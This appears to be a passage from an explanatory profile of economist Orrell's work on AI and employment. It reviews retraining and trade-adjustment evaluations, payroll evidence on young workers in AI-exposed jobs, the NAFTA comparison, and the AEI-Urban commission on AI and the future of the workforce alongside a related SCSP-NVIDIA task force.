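Structured Choice, the version meant to give workers the least freedom, greatly increased long-term earnings compared with usual practice. Perez-Johnson and colleagues estimate that larger, more flexible awards combined with counseling could bring net benefits of about $41,000 a person over 20 years. Maximum Choice, the most self-directed version, got more people to use an account than Guided Choice did (66 percent against 59 percent), but only 4 percent of Maximum Choice participants asked for more counseling.

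Counselors in Structured Choice were supposed to steer people toward courses with a high return and refuse poor choices, but they felt uncomfortable doing so and usually let workers decide. The experiment therefore supports combining larger accounts with good advice, and Orrell recommends both. It can't show whether the money or the advice made the difference, and it doesn't show that workers do best when left to choose alone.

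His claim about trade assistance is less well supported. He writes that evaluations have found "strong, long-term improvements" in employment and wages. The best evidence is Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor be Retrained?*. Some government investigators approved applications more readily than others, and cases were assigned to them almost at random, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who got it had earned about $50,000 more after ten years. Orrell and Veldran had described this as a gain over people's "working lives," which is longer than the study covered.

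The ETA's own evaluation was much less favorable. D'Amico and Schochet compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that in the fourth year participants earned either about the same or $3,300 less. The program's costs exceeded its benefits, leaving aside any help it gave in winning support for free trade. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which urges Congress to end the program, cites three earlier evaluations that also found it ineffective.

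The two results may be compatible. Many participants spent years in training and then looked for work during a severe recession, so a four-year study could have missed later gains. Hyman's method is also better at separating the program's effect from differences between workers. Congress would have reason to test a new version, but Orrell should have mentioned the official evaluation.

### The case for a larger middle

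AEI has also published the opposite view. *The End of Work?* (Faster, Please!, February 2026) argued that AI is more likely to change office jobs than to eliminate them. A job combines many tasks, some of which require trust or a person to take responsibility, and large companies are slow to reorganize. About 60 percent of Americans work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

The article also draws on David Autor, an economist who argues that AI can spread expertise. With good software, a nurse could take on more diagnosis and a paralegal could draft complex documents. People with solid but ordinary training could then do work once reserved for an elite, and the middle of the labor market would grow. Studies of coding, customer support and writing have found that AI helps less experienced workers most. Orrell knew of these findings and wrote in the June 2025 report that AI might raise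 the value of workers with less ability.

He and Autor differ on what employers will do with the improvement. If a beginner with AI can do an expert's work, a company could hire more beginners or employ fewer people overall. Much depends on whether customers buy more when the price falls. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, points out that in the 19th century machines eliminated most of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, yet textile employment grew for over a century because people bought much more cloth once it was cheap. Employment fell once people had enough cloth. Demand for software may still have plenty of room to grow. Demand for claims processing probably has less, because lowering its price doesn't increase the number of car accidents.

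### Jobs exposed to AI by mid-2026

The best current evidence comes from ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 percent.

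Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Companies were hiring fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. Over the same period, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

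Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed groups roughly halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points. That could mean that graduates are struggling for other reasons, or that AI replaces what colleges teach. Exposed occupations had also been losing ground since a boom early in the pandemic. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was only 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. Still, the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and the losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, so AI plausibly caused at least part of it.

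So far the evidence supports the optimists on the main question, because experienced office workers have not suffered the squeeze that Orrell predicted. It gives less support to Autor's explanation, under which beginners should gain most from AI, because companies are hiring fewer beginners in exposed occupations. Orrell was more accurate about skills, since experienced workers have done better in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. His warning may also prove right for some office workers without degrees. In occupations with few college graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30, which suggests that experience protects them less.

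These results show a gap in Automation Adjustment Assistance, which would help people who lose a job to automation. A 23-year-old who can't get hired at an insurance company has no layoff to certify and may never have earned enough to qualify for unemployment insurance. A larger training account would help that person more, if the course led to work that employers still hire beginners to do.

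## Directing a national commission on AI and work, 2026

In January 2026 CNBC ran a headline from the Davos economic summit that compared AI's effect on the labor market to a tsunami. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, read the headline to Orrell in a podcast interview, Scaling Laws' *Is this your last "job"?* (2026). Orrell called it clickbait and thought rising sea levels were a better comparison, because they leave people time to prepare. He expected AI to take years, maybe decades, to transform the economy.

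### Why Orrell expects slow change

Orrell compared AI most closely to electricity, which he said took the economy 20 years to absorb. Older factories ran on a central power source, so their owners built upward around it. Electric power let owners spread production across a single floor and move closer to workers and materials, but first they had to rebuild. He argued that companies will likewise have to redesign their work around AI, at a time when most of the available capital is going into AI infrastructure. He mentioned that a reported 95 percent of companies' AI trials had failed and said that every new technology goes through this.

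Figures on AI use give him some support. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) cites a May 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which found that about 45 percent of workers used generative AI but that it helped with only 6.3 percent of working hours. An August update from the GenAI Adoption Tracker gave lower figures, 40.5 and 5.3 percent. If few companies had reorganized yet, one would expect such small shares of working time. But AI reached all those workers without anyone having to rebuild a factory, and unlike electricity, it can do some of the redesign itself. The 20 years electricity took may therefore be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

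Orrell had also changed his mind about who gains first from AI. Until the fall of 2025 he thought young people would do best, because they would adapt to it most easily. By January he thought the biggest gains were going to people with 15 or 20 years of experience, who know their business well enough to see where AI would help. Beginners lack that knowledge, and companies now have less reason to teach it. Companies used to give new hires routine work partly to train future senior staff, but now they can automate that work.

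Orrell wanted policymakers to look at incentives that would keep entry-level jobs open. These could help the beginners his 2025 proposal, Automation Adjustment Assistance, would miss. He didn't describe how the incentives would work. Such subsidies can easily pay companies for beginners they would have hired anyway.

He advised young people to start with a problem they want to solve, then work out which skills it takes and where employers need them. He was doubtful about a new bachelor's degree in AI at the Oregon Institute of Technology, because nobody knows yet which jobs it should prepare students for. He was more interested in a program at Palantir, a data analysis company, which recruits people straight from high school and has them spend their first weeks studying the Constitution, the Federalist Papers and other founding documents. He hadn't decided whether the program as a whole was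 a good idea, but he thinks that history, philosophy and art make people better at learning new things, and he gave his own history degree as an example. He offered no evidence beyond his own case that humanities graduates adapt better than engineers, and the research he used in 2018 showed only that technical skills go out of date.

He was less persuasive about money. He said it is very hard to starve or freeze in the United States, so most people's real task is to find meaning, which Americans get largely from work. That is a good reason to take job loss seriously even in a rich country. But people who lose a long-held job usually earn much less for the rest of their careers, and many will have money problems even if they never go hungry.

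### The NAFTA comparison

On June 1, ten days before the commission's launch, the writer Aaron Renn released a podcast interview with Orrell titled *AI Is the New NAFTA*. It compared AI to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico from 1994 on. The comparison seems to be Orrell's own, at least as a question, since Renn introduces him as having written a series of articles "asking if AI is the new NAFTA."

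The comparison is mainly a warning about how government responds. Renn says the episode is about whether the country is about to repeat the mistakes of NAFTA, this time with knowledge workers hit first, and its last segment covers a coming "white-collar political disruption." Orrell had made the underlying argument in January, when he told Scaling Laws that the country made a "horrible mistake" during the automation and trade shocks of the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s. He estimated that 80 or 90 percent of Americans are better off today than before those shocks, but said that millions were left behind and that the government had no well-considered plan for helping them into new work.

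The comparison would contradict Orrell's earlier work if it were meant to explain why factory jobs disappeared. In the June 2025 report, he had blamed automation, not trade, for most of the losses. In January he put the two causes together, which makes sense if his subject is what happens to workers afterward. A laid-off machinist needs the same help whether the job was automated or moved to Mexico. Still, NAFTA is an odd name for a problem that he thinks machines mostly caused. It probably appeals to him because voters remember it and because there was no similar treaty on automation to name instead.

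Orrell's claim that there was no real plan also needs qualifying. Congress had created Trade Adjustment Assistance more than 30 years before NAFTA, and he himself wants to revive it for automation. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the program failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. If that is right, NAFTA shows that a program can exist for decades and still leave most of the damage unaddressed, and a version for automation would face the same danger. Equitable Growth also recommends limiting job losses in the first place, whereas Orrell concentrates on helping people adapt.

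New research suggests that NAFTA did more harm than Orrell implied. In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) compared parts of the country that faced more and less competition from Mexican imports. In an area with average exposure, age-adjusted annual mortality rose by 0.68 percent over the 15 years after NAFTA took effect. The increase was especially large among working-age men. The economists calculate that the harm from these deaths outweighs the benefits to the country that earlier studies estimated.

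The comparison may not extend to office work. In the same study, Finkelstein and colleagues found that during other local downturns, mortality rose where manufacturing jobs disappeared but fell where other kinds of jobs did. Claims processors and programmers may therefore fare better than factory workers did. However, none of these downturns involved a machine permanently replacing an office occupation, so the study can't settle the question.

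Allison Schrager, a Bloomberg columnist whose article ArcaMax carried, also compared AI with NAFTA, because companies are adopting AI remarkably fast. She expects new jobs and other benefits to outweigh the losses but wants the harm to people taken seriously. Orrell agrees about the harm and the benefits but expects the change to be slow. If he is right about the pace, the government has more time to prepare than it had in the 1990s.

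### Risks other than job loss

Orrell does not appear to have published a view on the dangers that most concern AI safety researchers, such as systems that escape human control or help people make weapons. In January he said that "the Terminator scenario is not a real thing," but he was urging people not to pick a career out of fear of disaster, so the remark shouldn't be taken as a considered judgment on whether advanced AI could be catastrophic.

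On October 5, AEI published his article "Doctor, Patient, and AI," which concerns a risk to the quality of services. He argued that AI will make health care more efficient only if it balances the doctor's objective knowledge with the patient's own understanding, according to the summary AEI ran beneath its Faster, Please! article. In 2025 he had listed diagnosis and treatment with AI as work that would grow. He now added a condition, again giving weight to the knowledge people gain from experience.

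### How the AEI-Urban commission works

In the January interview, Orrell said he was working on a project about what government could do if AI displaced as many workers as people feared. The project was probably an early version of the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which AEI and the Urban Institute, a center-left research organization in Washington, launched on June 11. Its co-chairs are Gina Raimondo, a Democrat who was commerce secretary under President Biden, and Paul Ryan, a Republican former Speaker of the House.

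Orrell directs the commission with Elisabeth Jacobs, who runs WorkRise, an Urban Institute program. When it announced its members on September 10, the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce (2026) said that the two co-directors guide its day-to-day work, while a team of researchers gives the commissioners evidence on AI development and regulation, economics, job market data, training, public benefits, business practices and the effects on particular places. Orrell can therefore influence which questions the commissioners study, but the recommendations will be theirs as well as his.

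The 20 commissioners come from different sides of the debate. Claude Cummings Jr. is president of the Communications Workers of America, a union, and Joshua Bolten heads the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. The economists include Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Michael Strain of AEI, and Erik Brynjolfsson, whose payroll study found fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI. Harry Holzer, who worked with Orrell on the Workforce Futures Initiative, is also a member. In the Georgetown McCourt School's *Two McCourt Professors Named to Bipartisan AI and Workforce Commission*, he said that AI will make the country richer but that policy has to ensure people share the gains broadly. Others run colleges, charities and research groups. No commissioner is listed as holding a post at a leading AI developer.

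Over 12 months the commission will pursue six lines of research and hold listening sessions, worker panels, roundtables and employer visits. It plans to publish policy playbooks during that work, then a synthesis report in 2027. It had posted no playbooks by September 10, and none appears to have come out since.

The playbooks may be hard to write. The Workforce Futures Initiative also set out to produce playbooks of proven methods but found few, and the new commission has about a year. Interviews and site visits can reveal problems that statistics miss, but they can't show whether a training program raises earnings. The commission could still be useful if it said plainly which of its proposals have succeeded in trials and which are guesses.

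### Several futures instead of one forecast

On its homepage, the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce promises to help the country prepare for "multiple possible AI futures," because AI is too uncertain for any one organization to deal with alone. Forecasts differ so widely that a plan based on one would be badly wrong if another proved true. In April 2026 the Boston Consulting Group estimated that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs within five years, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). Orrell expects a gradual change, and employment data through mid-2026 showed no widespread losses.

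The commission has not published its scenarios, but a similar exercise shows how the method works. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, held a workshop in July 2026 with 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organizations. Its *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how the participants mapped two very different futures and worked backward to find steps worth taking in 2026 in either case. Better job market data would qualify because it is needed in every scenario, while paying an income to millions of people who can't find work would make sense only in a severe one.

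Planning this way also lets people with different expectations, such as Raimondo and Orrell, agree on what to prepare. Raimondo told the Associated Press that AI could cause enough unemployment to "destabilize our country and our democracy," which is far more alarming than anything Orrell said in January.

A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, already seems to have little support at the top of the commission. Broadband Breakfast's *Up to 50 Million Jobs Could Be Vulnerable to AI* (2026) reports that Raimondo said at the launch that the goal was for Americans to prosper through "dignified work" and not through a basic income. Orrell's view of work as a source of meaning suggests he may agree. But if AI did most jobs better and more cheaply than people, job training would not be enough. A commission that takes that possibility seriously would at least have to compare a basic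 income with other ways of supporting people.

### Funding and overlapping members

The commission invites donations from philanthropies, companies and individuals on its homepage, but as of September 10 the page did not name any donors. Their identities matter because AI companies have a stake in the commission's conclusions. These companies would presumably prefer that the government pay for retraining rather than tax automation or slow it down.

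Raimondo also runs RAISE US, a separate nonprofit that started in June 2026 with more than $500 million to test new kinds of training with states and employers. Its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and Ryan and Brynjolfsson are among its advisers. These ties don't show that AI companies influence the commission, but a public list of donors would make it easier to judge whether they do.

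Raimondo and Brynjolfsson also sat on a third body, the Task Force on AI and the Future of Work. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, set it up with the chipmaker NVIDIA. SCSP (2026) announced the members in March.

| | AEI-Urban commission | SCSP-NVIDIA task force |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs | Gina Raimondo and Paul Ryan | Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds, an NVIDIA co-founder and SCSP's president |
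| Other members | 20, including a union president | 7, including an OpenAI policy chief but no union leader |
| Results | Playbooks during the year, synthesis report in 2027 | 10 findings and 19 recommendations in December 2026 |

The task force reached conclusions close to Orrell's. SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* finds no mass unemployment from AI and mixed evidence on entry-level hiring. It proposes adjustment assistance for workers displaced by AI, lifelong learning accounts and a partnership to combine government and private data on jobs, which all resemble ideas in Orrell's 2025 report. It also proposes paid residencies for beginners, a more definite answer to the entry-level problem than Orrell gave in January. Because Raimondo and Brynjolfsson belong to both groups, any agreement between the groups will be weaker evidence than agreement between panels with separate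 members.

The task force's most distinctive idea is to set triggers in advance. For example, Congress might decide now that unemployment benefits will last longer once job losses in certain occupations pass a set level. Help would then arrive without a new political fight, and the government would spend little if the losses never came. Choosing what to measure is difficult, since a trigger tied to layoffs would miss the young people whom companies don't hire in the first place.

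Groups like these can only advise. EconoTimes pointed out that the task force's recommendations are not law and have no confirmed government funding, and that its proposed "AI Prosperity Fund" has no set amount or definite source of money. Warner and Rounds have introduced a bill to create another commission, a federal one that would include members of Congress, according to GovCIO's *Lawmakers Eye Coordinated Strategy for AI Workforce Development*. The AEI-Urban commission hopes to gain influence by reaching presidential candidates while they are still writing their platforms for 2028.
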